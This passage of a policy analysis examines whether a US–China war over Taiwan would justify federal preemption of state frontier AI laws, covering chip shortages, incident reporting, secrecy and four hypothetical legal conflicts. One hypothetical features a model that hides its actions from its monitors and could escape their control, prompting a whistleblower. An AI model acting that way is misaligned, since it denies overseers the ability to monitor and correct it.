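Without a new statute, war would give the president more occasions to use powers he already has. He could make agreements with allies, place priority orders under the Defense Production Act and direct military operations. These actions could override state duties that actually interfered with them, but they would not let him cancel SB 53 for every developer and model. To do that, he would need a broad reading of *Garamendi*, which is unlikely to succeed after *Medellín*.

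The government could still gain a good deal from a case it would eventually lose. Maine's regulators never got their sworn answer from Verizon because Woodcock's temporary order blocked them until Congress changed the law about 17 months later. If a state tried to force a developer to hand over information that the Defense Department called dangerous, a judge who had to rule quickly during a war would probably be tempted to pause the demand before studying the law.

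## How a war over Taiwan would change the argument

Nobody appears to have published an argument that a war over Taiwan would justify overriding state AI laws, although articles about preemption often mention China and articles about Taiwan often mention AI chips. ML Strategies' *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) comes about as close as any publication, covering preemption and chip export controls side by side. Most claims about wartime therefore have to be inferred from chip supplies, the peacetime evidence and the politics of 2026.

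### Three kinds of war

In a blockade, China stops chips and other exports from leaving Taiwan while American forces stay out of the fighting. In a short war, American forces fight China for a few weeks or months, and in a long war, for a year or more. The rough calculations in this section assume a six-month blockade, a two-month short war and a two-year long war.

Any of these would do great economic damage. *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026) cites estimates that a blockade would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and an all-out war $10 trillion, with much of the loss tied to chips.

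### American dependence on Taiwanese chips

TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, produces more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, cites a 2023 US International Trade Commission paper that put Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 92%. The United States had none of that capacity in 2022.

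The United States now makes some of these chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory began high-volume production in late 2024 and makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. In May 2026, Pollard and Brown estimated that it produced at most 24,000 wafers (silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month, or about 2.3% of the advanced wafers they expected the world to produce that year. It was the only one of six planned Arizona factories operating in early 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Another Stimson Center analysis forecasts that Taiwan will keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

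These are shares of world production, not American use. Michigan Public (2025) reported that TSMC gets 70% of its revenue from the United States. If American customers also buy 70% of the world's advanced wafers and got everything the Arizona factory made, its output would meet about 3.3% of their demand. This is a rough estimate, because a country's share of revenue can differ from its share of wafers.

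Arizona's contribution could be even smaller in a blockade. AI chips need advanced packaging, a step that combines several chips into one unit, and TSMC's Arizona packaging plant will not open until about 2029. Until then, some chips made in Arizona may have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

The Trade Commission paper estimated that a major disruption could raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. But that figure is for logic chips in general, and a developer that needed the newest ones might find none for sale. Existing data centers would keep running, so a blockade would first stop developers from expanding.

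### The four premises in wartime

The table gives a judgment on each premise of the national-security argument and on the two related arguments about disclosure and federal expertise. All the judgments are inferences.

| Claim | Blockade | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American security depends on staying ahead in AI | Somewhat stronger | Stronger for models already in use | Much stronger |
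| State laws slow developers enough to matter | Weaker | Stronger if a useful model is awaiting release | Weaker for the current laws |
| A single federal rule would be faster and as safe | Little change | Weaker | Stronger if the rule is strict |
| Federal law should therefore displace state laws | Little change | Stronger for a few duties | Stronger for a uniform rule |
| Public reports help adversaries | Stronger | Much stronger | Much stronger |
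| Federal officials know more than state officials | Stronger | Much stronger | Stronger, if agencies can cope |

#### Whether a lead matters more

A lead in AI would probably be worth more in any of these wars than in peacetime. The clearest reason is hacking, where the best American models were far ahead of China's Kimi K3 in government tests. In a war, each side would want to break into the other's networks at once, and a hospital or power company could switch to a better defensive model within days.

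The military is slow to put new technology into weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". It also finds that American military operations in 2026 exposed shallow stocks of munitions and limits on industrial capacity. If the military needs six months to test and install an AI model, one released in the first week of a two-month war will arrive too late. In a short war, then, the models already in service matter most, and developing new ones faster can do little to help.

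If the war instead lasted two years, developers might release several generations of models, and the military could adopt some of them. Even so, a 93-day lead in AI would not make up for running out of missiles.

#### Months without chips and days of paperwork

The second premise is that state laws slow developers enough to matter. Nobody has measured how many days the three frontier laws cost a developer, so any comparison with a chip shortage has to assume a figure. The one here rests on five assumptions:

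- A developer needs 60,000 more chips to train its next model and normally receives 10,000 a month.
- During the conflict it receives 500 a month, or 5% of normal. That is slightly more than Arizona's rough share, to allow for stockpiles and other suppliers.
- Deliveries return to normal as soon as the conflict ends, unless the table says otherwise.
- Training cannot begin until every chip has arrived.
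- State duties delay the finished model by 14 days. This is probably too high, since none of the laws makes a developer wait for approval of a report.

In peacetime the developer would receive its 60,000 chips in six months. In a six-month blockade it would receive only 3,000 and would then need another 5.7 months to get the other 57,000, a delay of about 173 days.

| Conflict | Days lost to the chip shortage | Days lost to state duties | State duties' share of the delay |
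|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month blockade | 173 | 14 | 7% |
| Two-month war, Taiwan's factories undamaged | 58 | 14 | 19% |
| Two-month war, factories closed for another year | 404 | 14 | 3% |
| Two-year war | 693 | 14 | 2% |

On these assumptions, state duties would matter much less than chips. Shortening the blockade's chip delay by a tenth, perhaps by directing scarce chips to frontier developers, would save 17 days, while canceling every state duty would save 14.

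The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude releases with fewer than 10^26 operations, so some useful models may need few or no new chips. For a model that needed none, the shortage would add no delay, and the total delay would be 14 days, as in peacetime. Developers might also run short of chips for serving customers before they ran short of chips for training.

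Chips account for most of the delay, but the small remainder can still do harm. If an air-defense unit needs a model by a certain date, 14 more days matter however long the chips took. Chinese developers might lose some of their own chips in a blockade, but if they did not, a 173-day delay would turn a 93-day American lead into an 80-day lag. Two more weeks might then be very harmful.

The second premise is strongest in a short war. If a developer had a much better model ready when fighting began and spent 14 days on a transparency report, the delay would take up almost a quarter of a two-month war. But a narrow remedy would be enough. Congress could let the developer supply the model first and publish the report later, much as the FRONTIER Act would for models supplied under confidentiality obligations.

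By contrast, a state licensing review that took four months would delay each model more than half as long as a six-month blockade would. In wartime, Congress would have good reason to stop a state from imposing that delay.

#### A new federal system during a war

The third premise, that a federal rule would be faster and as safe, depends partly on how long the war lasts. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its introduced form on the first day of fighting, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. A two-month war would end about four months before the system started, and a six-month blockade would end just as it was starting. If the act ended state reporting duties immediately, the government could receive fewer reports during either conflict than it did before.

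In a long war, a federal office would have time to hire people and learn the work. But it would compete for staff with every other part of the war effort. The FRONTIER Act would put the office in the Commerce Department, which was already managing $33 billion in chip grants and $7 billion in loans by January 2026, according to Pollard and Brown. The same department would have to deal with a chip blockade. CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the draft of the Great American AI Act proposed one, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

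Supporters could answer that wars quickly bring money and talent to Washington. That is a fair point about a two-year war, but it applies much less to the first two months.

The fourth step of the argument is that if a federal rule is good, state laws should end. A blockade in which American forces are not fighting would strengthen this step less than the other steps. Combat would strengthen the case for ending state-law duties that affect military work, but it still would not be a reason for California to stop protecting an employee who reports that a developer has left its model weights unguarded.

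### Secrets and federal expertise

War would probably most strengthen two arguments that advocates of preemption seldom stress in peacetime. The first is that public reports help adversaries. In peacetime, a detail from a safety report might save Chinese engineers a few weeks of work. In a war, if a report revealed that a model used to guard a port tends to miss a certain kind of intrusion, an attacker could use that information the same night.

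Confidential reports would also be at greater risk. Suppose five offices hold the same sensitive report: one federal office, one each in California and New York, and two in Illinois. If each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one loses the report is about 4.9%, compared with 1% if only the federal office holds it. If Chinese intelligence tries harder in wartime and each office's risk rises to 5%, the chance becomes about 23%, compared with 5%. The added risk from the extra copies rises from about four percentage points to nearly 18.

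The percentages are invented, and the danger depends on what the reports contain. The state laws require only a short, plain statement about an incident, and a spy might learn very little from it. States could also reduce the risk without giving up their role. The federal office could hold the details, tell each state that an incident had occurred, and send the rest when it was safe.

Even a blockade would strengthen this argument, since both sides would be preparing for combat. In a long war, some secrets would become outdated as developers replaced the models those secrets described, so there would be less reason to withhold the old reports.

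The second argument is that federal officials know things that state officials do not. During a war, intelligence about Chinese weapons and hacking would change daily, and a state official without a security clearance could not judge which model was too dangerous to release. This gap matters most in a short war, because in a long one the federal government would have time to clear a few officials in each state and share the intelligence with them.

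States would still know more than the federal government about some things. If an attacker sabotaged the model that an Illinois water company used to control its pumps, the state's emergency agency would need to know within hours and would probably help restore the water. A federal office could pass on the warning unless it was overwhelmed with its own work.

A war would also create pressure to move AI oversight into agencies that work in secret. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Representative Trahan says her bill would keep responsibility with the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". A wartime government might well prefer the Defense Department. It could then draw on better intelligence, but the public would find it harder to learn whether anyone was checking the models.

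### Reasons to want more oversight in wartime

Many of the same facts support stricter rules. If China and the United States were at war, China would have more reason to steal American models and less to fear from getting caught. Suppose the chance of losing a model to theft is 4% in peacetime and 20% in wartime, and a security rule would halve it. If theft would erase a 93-day lead, the rule would save an average of about two days of lead in peacetime and nine in wartime. In wartime, an official who cared only about the lead should therefore accept a delay of up to nine days for better security.

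The state laws contain no such rule, so wartime theft is a stronger reason to add a strict federal duty than to preserve every state duty.

Sabotage would also become more attractive. An enemy who altered a model that planned military supply routes might do more damage than one who copied it. Commanders would want new models quickly, so developers might shorten their tests. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of Congress were already worried about developers losing control of frontier models after several cyber incidents.

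A commander might reasonably accept a risk in battle that no company should accept when it sells a chatbot. If a model had a 2% chance of failing badly but would probably stop a missile attack, using it could be the safer choice. But the commander would know about the 2% only if someone had tested the model and reported the results honestly.

Incident reports would be more useful for the same reason. If one developer found that an intruder had altered its training data, others could look for the same changes in theirs. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes plans to revise the FRONTIER Act so that developers must report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. A failed attempt to steal model weights might count as a near miss, and during a war it could be the first warning of a campaign against several companies.

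The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that governments should build "the institutions, information channels and legal authorities" for handling advanced AI before they face a crisis. It also argues that some safety policies hinder innovation very little. A working incident-reporting system is a plausible example. Closing the states' reporting channels at the start of a war, before a federal channel was ready, would go against LawAI's advice to prepare early.

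### How preemption could pass during a war

A war would give supporters of preemption a better chance in Congress, whether or not it strengthened their argument. Congress would have to fund the war, and members could attach a preemption clause to a spending bill that few colleagues would risk opposing. Even without a war, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for defense for fiscal year 2027, and it listed China first among the adversaries that justified the spending.

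Republicans made a last-minute attempt of this kind with the 2025 defense bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), written during that attempt, points to a danger of hurried drafting. Preemption proposals often preserve "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI found few cases that help explain what the phrase would mean for AI. Courts might need years to settle its meaning, so a short war could end before anyone knew which state laws Congress had suspended.

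The president would find his own party receptive. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its edge over China, according to Roll Call. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Both statements would be easy to adapt to a wartime argument for preemption, though neither man was talking about Taiwan or state law.

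Technology companies would also push for preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported in May that major firms were increasingly lobbying for a single national framework. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying of all kinds in one quarter of 2025, and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year before. Developers do not all agree on preemption, and Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. But a war would give every major developer more influence, because the military would need its models. Wu argues that technology companies are already taking on a geopolitical role as national security comes to dominate AI policy.

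#### Why the China argument might fail again

The appeal to China failed twice in Congress in 2025. It did not prevent the moratorium's 99 to 1 defeat, and it failed again with the defense bill that autumn. Trahan now calls the argument "debunked", because California's law has been in force since January 2026 and many leading AI companies are still based in the state.

That goes too far. Companies rarely move within eleven months, and moving would not help much because SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are based. Her evidence shows that the law has not caused an obvious disaster, but it can't show what a stricter law would do during a war.

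War also does not guarantee deference to a president. The House Armed Services Committee approved its 2027 defense bill only after politically charged debates about the war with Iran, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing a column by the journalist Casey Newton, lists the war among the reasons voters punished Republicans in November. A Chinese attack on American ships might unite Congress in a way the Iran war did not, but a blockade that left American forces out of the fighting probably would not.

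#### A Democratic Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He expects that in early 2027 Congress will pass a frontier AI bill that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and preempts less state law. He also thinks members will fear industry campaign groups less because those groups did so badly.

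By Hashim's figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes and would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto power. Biometric Update expected Senate procedure and industry lobbying to limit a Democratic majority as well.

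Democrats do not oppose every federal AI law. The law firm Morgan Lewis finds sharper disagreement over preemption, and some House Democrats and Senator Brian Schatz have introduced a bill to forbid it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call.

A Democratic Congress has sided with a Republican president over the states on a question of security before. In July 2008, it ended the state inquiries into telephone surveillance. But that ban was narrow, since it protected only help given to intelligence agencies.

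Democrats could also add a federal floor for frontier models to a must-pass bill, and a president who urgently needed money for a war would find it hard to veto. In June 2026, when Republicans still held both chambers, the Washington Legal Foundation commentary argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. After the elections, a wartime law would most likely combine real federal duties with a limited ban on state ones. A moratorium without those duties would need a shock large enough to make most Democrats drop a position they had just campaigned on.

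### Uniform rules with an end date

A war over Taiwan would give the federal government good reasons to want one deadline for urgent reports and one office to hold secret ones. These are reasons for uniform rules, but not for weak ones, since war would make theft and sabotage more likely, or for permanent ones, since the emergency would end.

The FRONTIER Act shows that a uniform rule can be demanding. By contrast, according to LawAI, the 2025 moratorium would have displaced a very broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing", which was unprecedented. LawAI notes that even when Congress deregulated airline fares, it left in place state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the duties of airport security staff.

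Congress could tie preemption to the emergency with an expiry date, for example by setting a fixed term like the three years in the June 2026 draft. After a six-month blockade, a three-year ban would continue for two and a half years without that justification. In a four-year war, the ban would lapse a year before the fighting ended unless Congress renewed it.

Congress could instead let the ban last until the war ended, but someone would have to decide when that was. Federal control of the railroads outlasted the armistice of 1918 because the statute tied its end to a peace treaty. A blockade might end gradually without a treaty, and a president who disliked state AI laws would have little reason to declare the war over.

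Short terms that require renewal fit the three cases better. With a 180-day term, a two-month war would need no renewal, a six-month blockade would need one, and a two-year war would need four. Congress could vote on each renewal, though gridlock might end the protection at a bad moment. Or it could let the president renew, but only with a written finding that named the state duty and the harm it would do. One model is the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which also need a new finding at each renewal. Under the act, Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). An outer limit of perhaps two years, which only Congress could extend, would keep the president from renewing indefinitely.

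Developers could object that rules which switch off and on are hard to plan for. A wartime law could make planning easier by requiring them to keep the same records throughout and changing only who received the records and when the public saw them. It should also require developers to send the states any postponed reports once the ban expired, except for details that were still secret. Otherwise a company that had serious incidents during the war would never have to tell California about them.

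An expiry date offers limited protection against a temporary ban becoming permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act began in 1998 as a three-year ban on new state taxes, and Congress kept extending it until it made the ban permanent in 2016. Companies used to a wartime ban on state AI rules would lobby Congress to extend it or make it permanent too.

The federal duties should not expire along with the ban, as they would have under the June draft. After a war, states would need time to restart their own systems, and Chinese intelligence would still want the models.

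## Four possible conflicts between state duties and wartime orders

The four cases below are hypothetical. In each, one duty in the state laws could conflict with one kind of federal instruction. All take place in 2028, when every Illinois duty is in force and American forces are fighting China near Taiwan. The developer is large, based in California, and has customers in all three states.

The outcome may differ under present law, under section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and under the same act with Rep. Lori Trahan's floor. For section 9(b), the cases follow the reading in the summary from Trahan's office, under which the act would preempt the three existing laws. No court has decided any of these questions, so the outcomes are inferences from the texts.

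### A public report on a secret model

The developer fine-tunes a released frontier model on classified naval data and supplies the new version to the Pacific Fleet for tracking submarines. The contract forbids the developer to reveal that this version exists.

All three states require a transparency report by the day a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. The Navy could therefore test the model for months before the reporting duty began, which would happen when sailors started to rely on it.

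California's exception for federal contracts would then apply, because the company cannot both keep the model secret and publish a report on it. New York's law probably would not cover the model, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

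Illinois has no contract exception, and its transparency section has no such geographic limit. The developer could redact the model's uses, test results and release date, and could omit its reasons for a redaction if they would reveal the secret. But even a fully redacted document would reveal that a new model existed. If the government had classified that fact, federal secrecy law would forbid the developer to publish it, and conflict preemption should excuse the developer from the Illinois duty. If the fact was sensitive but unclassified, the developer would have a weaker defense.

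The FRONTIER Act would solve this problem by letting the developer postpone the public report. Section 9(b) would remove the Illinois duty. If federal law set only a floor, the duty could return, because Illinois could argue that publishing immediately protects people better than publishing later. Congress could prevent that by adding one sentence that applies the postponement to reports required by state law.

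### A theft the FBI wants to keep quiet

On March 1, Chinese operators copy the developer's model weights, and its engineers notice the next day. No state report is due, because nobody has been hurt. On March 10, the operators use the stolen model to attack a hospital's network, and a patient dies. On March 12, the developer learns that its model was used in the attack.

The theft has now arguably resulted in a death, which makes it a critical safety incident. Reports are due to New York and Illinois on March 15 and to California on March 27. The FBI has found the operators' servers and is watching them. It asks the company to tell nobody until mid-April.

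A request does not override state law. The FBI can demand some customer records through a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, and can forbid the company to reveal the demand, but that prohibition would not cover the theft itself. The government can also classify what its own agents learn about the servers, but generally not what a private company's engineers find on the company's own computers.

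The state laws offer the developer little help. Their redaction clauses cover documents that developers publish, not incident reports. An agent's phone call is not a term of a federal contract, so California's exception would not apply unless an earlier contract required silence. The developer also could not follow a federal reporting rule instead, because no federal incident-reporting standard existed for New York to accept (Davis Polk, 2026).

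Under present law, the developer must report. It can limit the damage by keeping the reports short and not mentioning China or the FBI. If the hospital attack still threatens lives, the separate 24-hour duty requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority. The FBI might qualify, but telling it would not satisfy the ordinary reporting duties.

The FBI might go further and ask the company to deny the theft publicly. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. They exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, but a deliberate lie would be unlikely to qualify, so the company would be much safer saying nothing publicly.

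The federal and state governments would both have good reasons for their positions. Early warnings to hospitals could save patients but also alert the operators, who might move to servers the FBI had not found. A court could pause the state duties while it considered the danger, as the federal judge in Maine did in the telephone-surveillance dispute, but the company would need that order within three days.

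#### The same theft under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require a report by March 5, because it counts theft as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Section 9(b) would end the separate state reports, but state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal one. If the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois all did, four offices would hold it, including the Under Secretary's, which is as many as would receive reports under the three state laws. Attorneys general from the other 47 states could also ask for it.

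The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules for sending reports to the states securely. But no clause lets the Under Secretary withhold a report from an attorney general who has opted in, or excuses the developer from telling the Commerce Department when the FBI wants the matter kept secret. Preemption would therefore leave much of the secrecy problem unsolved.

A federal floor would probably leave the New York and Illinois deadlines in force alongside the federal one, unless those states accepted the federal report as equivalent. Even then, New York would require a copy at the same time.

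A delay clause would work better than either design. California, New York and Illinois have one in their data-breach laws, which let companies postpone notices to customers if law enforcement finds that the notices would impede an investigation. None of the three frontier laws includes a similar clause.

Federal securities rules offer a more detailed template. Public companies must tell investors about serious cyberattacks, but the U.S. attorney general can postpone the disclosure by finding in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. A second can add 30 more, and in extraordinary cases a third can add 60. A 30-day delay in reporting the model's theft would move the New York and Illinois deadlines from March 15 to April 14, which is about the delay the FBI wanted.

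### An order to skip the developer's own tests

In its safety framework, the developer promises to test a new model for bioweapons risk for 30 days before anyone outside the company uses it. On the fifth day of testing, the Defense Department places a priority order under the Defense Production Act and demands the model for missile defense.

All three states can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. None of their laws has a general exception for federal orders, though California's contract exception might apply if the order took the form of a contract.

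A simpler solution is for the developer to change its framework. It could amend the framework on the day the order arrives, deliver the model the next morning, and publish the amendment with a justification within 30 days. It could also add a procedure for urgent federal orders before a war.

A developer that refused to amend its framework would mainly be in dispute with the Defense Department. Current priority rules let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An unreleased model might qualify. If the order was valid and the developer obeyed it, section 707 of the Defense Production Act should protect the developer from a state penalty for skipping the tests.

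#### A stricter duty in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act could make this conflict worse. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers must follow their frameworks, and federal rules must set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents. If those rules required the bioweapons tests, the developer could not drop the tests just by amending its framework.

The bill also counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so delivering the model 25 days early could bring a penalty of up to $25 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue for the federal penalty. Section 707 would still give the developer a defense, but the duty at issue would be one that Congress had created.

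Section 9(b) might not remove California's version of the duty to follow a safety plan, because following a plan is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. A floor would leave the federal duty in place too.

Congress should address this conflict in the federal bill. It could let the defense secretary waive a particular test in writing for a particular military use. The waiver should require the developer to hand over every test result it has and list the tests it has not finished. Otherwise a commander might rely on the model without knowing what remains untested.

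### A whistleblower with a security clearance

A safety engineer at the company tests a model for a classified program. She concludes that the model is hiding its actions from its monitors and could escape their control. Her managers dismiss the warning, so she calls the California attorney general's office.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect her for making that call if she reasonably believes in the danger. Illinois's SB 315 includes a similar rule, but New York's act does not. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections, so a consultant who made the same call would have to rely on other laws.

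To get her clearance, the engineer promised to keep the federal government's secrets, and revealing them can be a crime. If she tells the attorney general only that a model is evading its monitors, and that fact is unclassified, state law protects her and she breaks no promise. But California law cannot excuse her for describing the weapon that the model controls to an official without a clearance.

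Her employer could also face a conflict. If the Defense Department suspended her clearance and the company took her off the project, she could ask a California judge for temporary relief. The judge must grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and the order would stay in effect during an appeal. The judge could require the company to keep paying her, but only the federal government could restore her clearance.

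California and Illinois both protect reports to "a federal authority," which gives an employee a better place to take classified details, such as the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with cleared investigators. A federal statute protects defense contractors' employees who report to the inspector general a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though separate rules apply to contractors working for intelligence agencies.

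Section 9(b) would change little because it covers disclosures and reports made "by a developer," not by its employees. A federal floor would also leave the whistleblower rules in place. Neither version would give the employee a protected way to report to the Under Secretary.

### Which conflicts are real

| Invented case | Present law | Section 9(b) | Federal floor | Narrow remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
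| Secret naval model | Mostly avoided; some risk in Illinois | Developer may postpone the public report | Illinois might demand earlier publication | Apply the postponement to state reports |
| Stolen weights | State reports due despite the FBI's request | Federal report due, with copies to states that opt in | State reports may be due too | Delay on a written federal finding |
| Skipped tests | Developer can amend its framework; section 707 may protect it | Federal framework duty, possibly with larger penalties | Same federal duty | Written waiver for a named military use |
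| Cleared whistleblower | Protection for unclassified reports; secrecy law limits the rest | Little change | Little change | Cleared officials to receive reports |

The theft is the clearest conflict, since the company must either disregard the FBI's request or miss the state deadlines. The state laws already avoid most of the conflict over the naval model and the skipped tests. The whistleblower's case involves a real conflict only if she needs to reveal classified facts or the government removes her from the project.

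Resolving these four conflicts does not require Congress to preempt a state's entire frontier AI law. Three require changing when a developer must report or which tests it must finish first. The fourth requires giving whistleblowers someone they can lawfully tell.

### Confidential channels to the states

The federal government already shares classified information with some state officials. Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010, created a program for giving them security clearances, usually up to the Secret level. A governor who signs a secrecy agreement can see classified information without a background investigation but cannot pass that access on to staff. Many states also have fusion centers, where state police and federal officers share intelligence. These centers often have cleared staff and secure computers.

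States would need few additional security clearances to carry out the three frontier laws. Eight would be enough to give each of the four state offices that receive incident reports two cleared officials. California's and Illinois's emergency agencies already work with federal security officials. New York's office is part of a financial regulator, so it might need to use a secure room belonging to the state police and get some training from them. These arrangements would take time, so the states would have to start before a war.

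Clearances would help in the whistleblower case if the federal government authorized her to speak to the cleared official. They would help less in the theft case, because an Illinois official who read a classified report about the hospital attack could not warn hospitals without federal permission. The FBI and the state would also have to agree on an unclassified warning, which might tell hospitals to update certain software without explaining why.

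Because the federal government controls security clearances and classification, an administration that opposed state AI laws could also refuse to clear state officials or classify more than necessary. States should therefore receive at least a brief unclassified notice that an incident has occurred, even if the details must wait.

Nuclear transport offers a model that does not depend on classification. Before shipping spent nuclear fuel, a company must notify the governor of each state on the route, or an official the governor has named. The officials must protect the schedule until at least ten days after the shipment enters the state. AI developers could likewise report stolen weights to one named official in each state, under a federal rule setting how long the official must keep the report secret.

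That would improve on SB 53, which limits access to reports about internal use to officials who need to know but does not apply that limit to every incident report. The states would still need a delay clause to handle a request to tell nobody at all.

Keeping AI incident reports confidential should not automatically prevent states from using them to enforce their laws. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, companies can voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in vital systems. The act protects those submissions from public-records laws and restricts their use in civil lawsuits. If AI incident reports received the same treatment, California might learn that a developer had ignored its own security plan but be unable to use the report to penalize it.

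### Could exemptions work quickly enough?

A supporter of broad preemption could reply that narrow exemptions work better in peacetime than in war. On the first day of a war, a developer might have reports due in three states and a military request for a new model within hours. Its lawyers would have to decide which exemption covered which document. Because a mistake could bring a penalty or reveal a secret, they would probably wait for federal officials to confirm each answer. Ten consecutive confirmations at three days each would take 30 days, or half of a two-month war.

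The supporter could add that any list of exemptions would be incomplete, because a real war would soon produce a fifth kind of conflict, and that Congress might not fix the gap in time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Broad preemption would at least let the developer act before Congress did.

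This is a serious objection, and it would defeat exemptions that required a hearing or a state's consent. A better exemption would take effect as soon as a designated federal official signed a one-page notice naming the state duty and the military operation it would harm. States could challenge the notice afterward. A developer that relied on it in good faith would face no penalty even if a court later found it invalid, much as section 707 protects companies that obey an invalid order.

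The same power could cover conflicts that nobody predicted. Congress could let the official suspend any state duty on frontier models for 30 days if the duty would interfere with a named operation. That would give the developer a clearer answer than section 9(b)'s ambiguous ban on "new" obligations.

Even a one-page notice could fail if the official's office was overwhelmed or an attack cut its communications. Congress could add an automatic two-week pause on publication and routine state reports for models in military use, starting when American forces enter combat. The 24-hour duty to warn an authority about danger to life should continue. So should every duty concerning models the military does not use, because delaying those reports would not help a commander.

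Officials might also sign notices just to spare a favored company embarrassment. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against such misuse of its own emergency orders by requiring the Commerce Department to send them to Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress could apply the same rule to these notices. An official who signed one to hide a company's failed safety test would then have to give a congressional committee a military reason for it.
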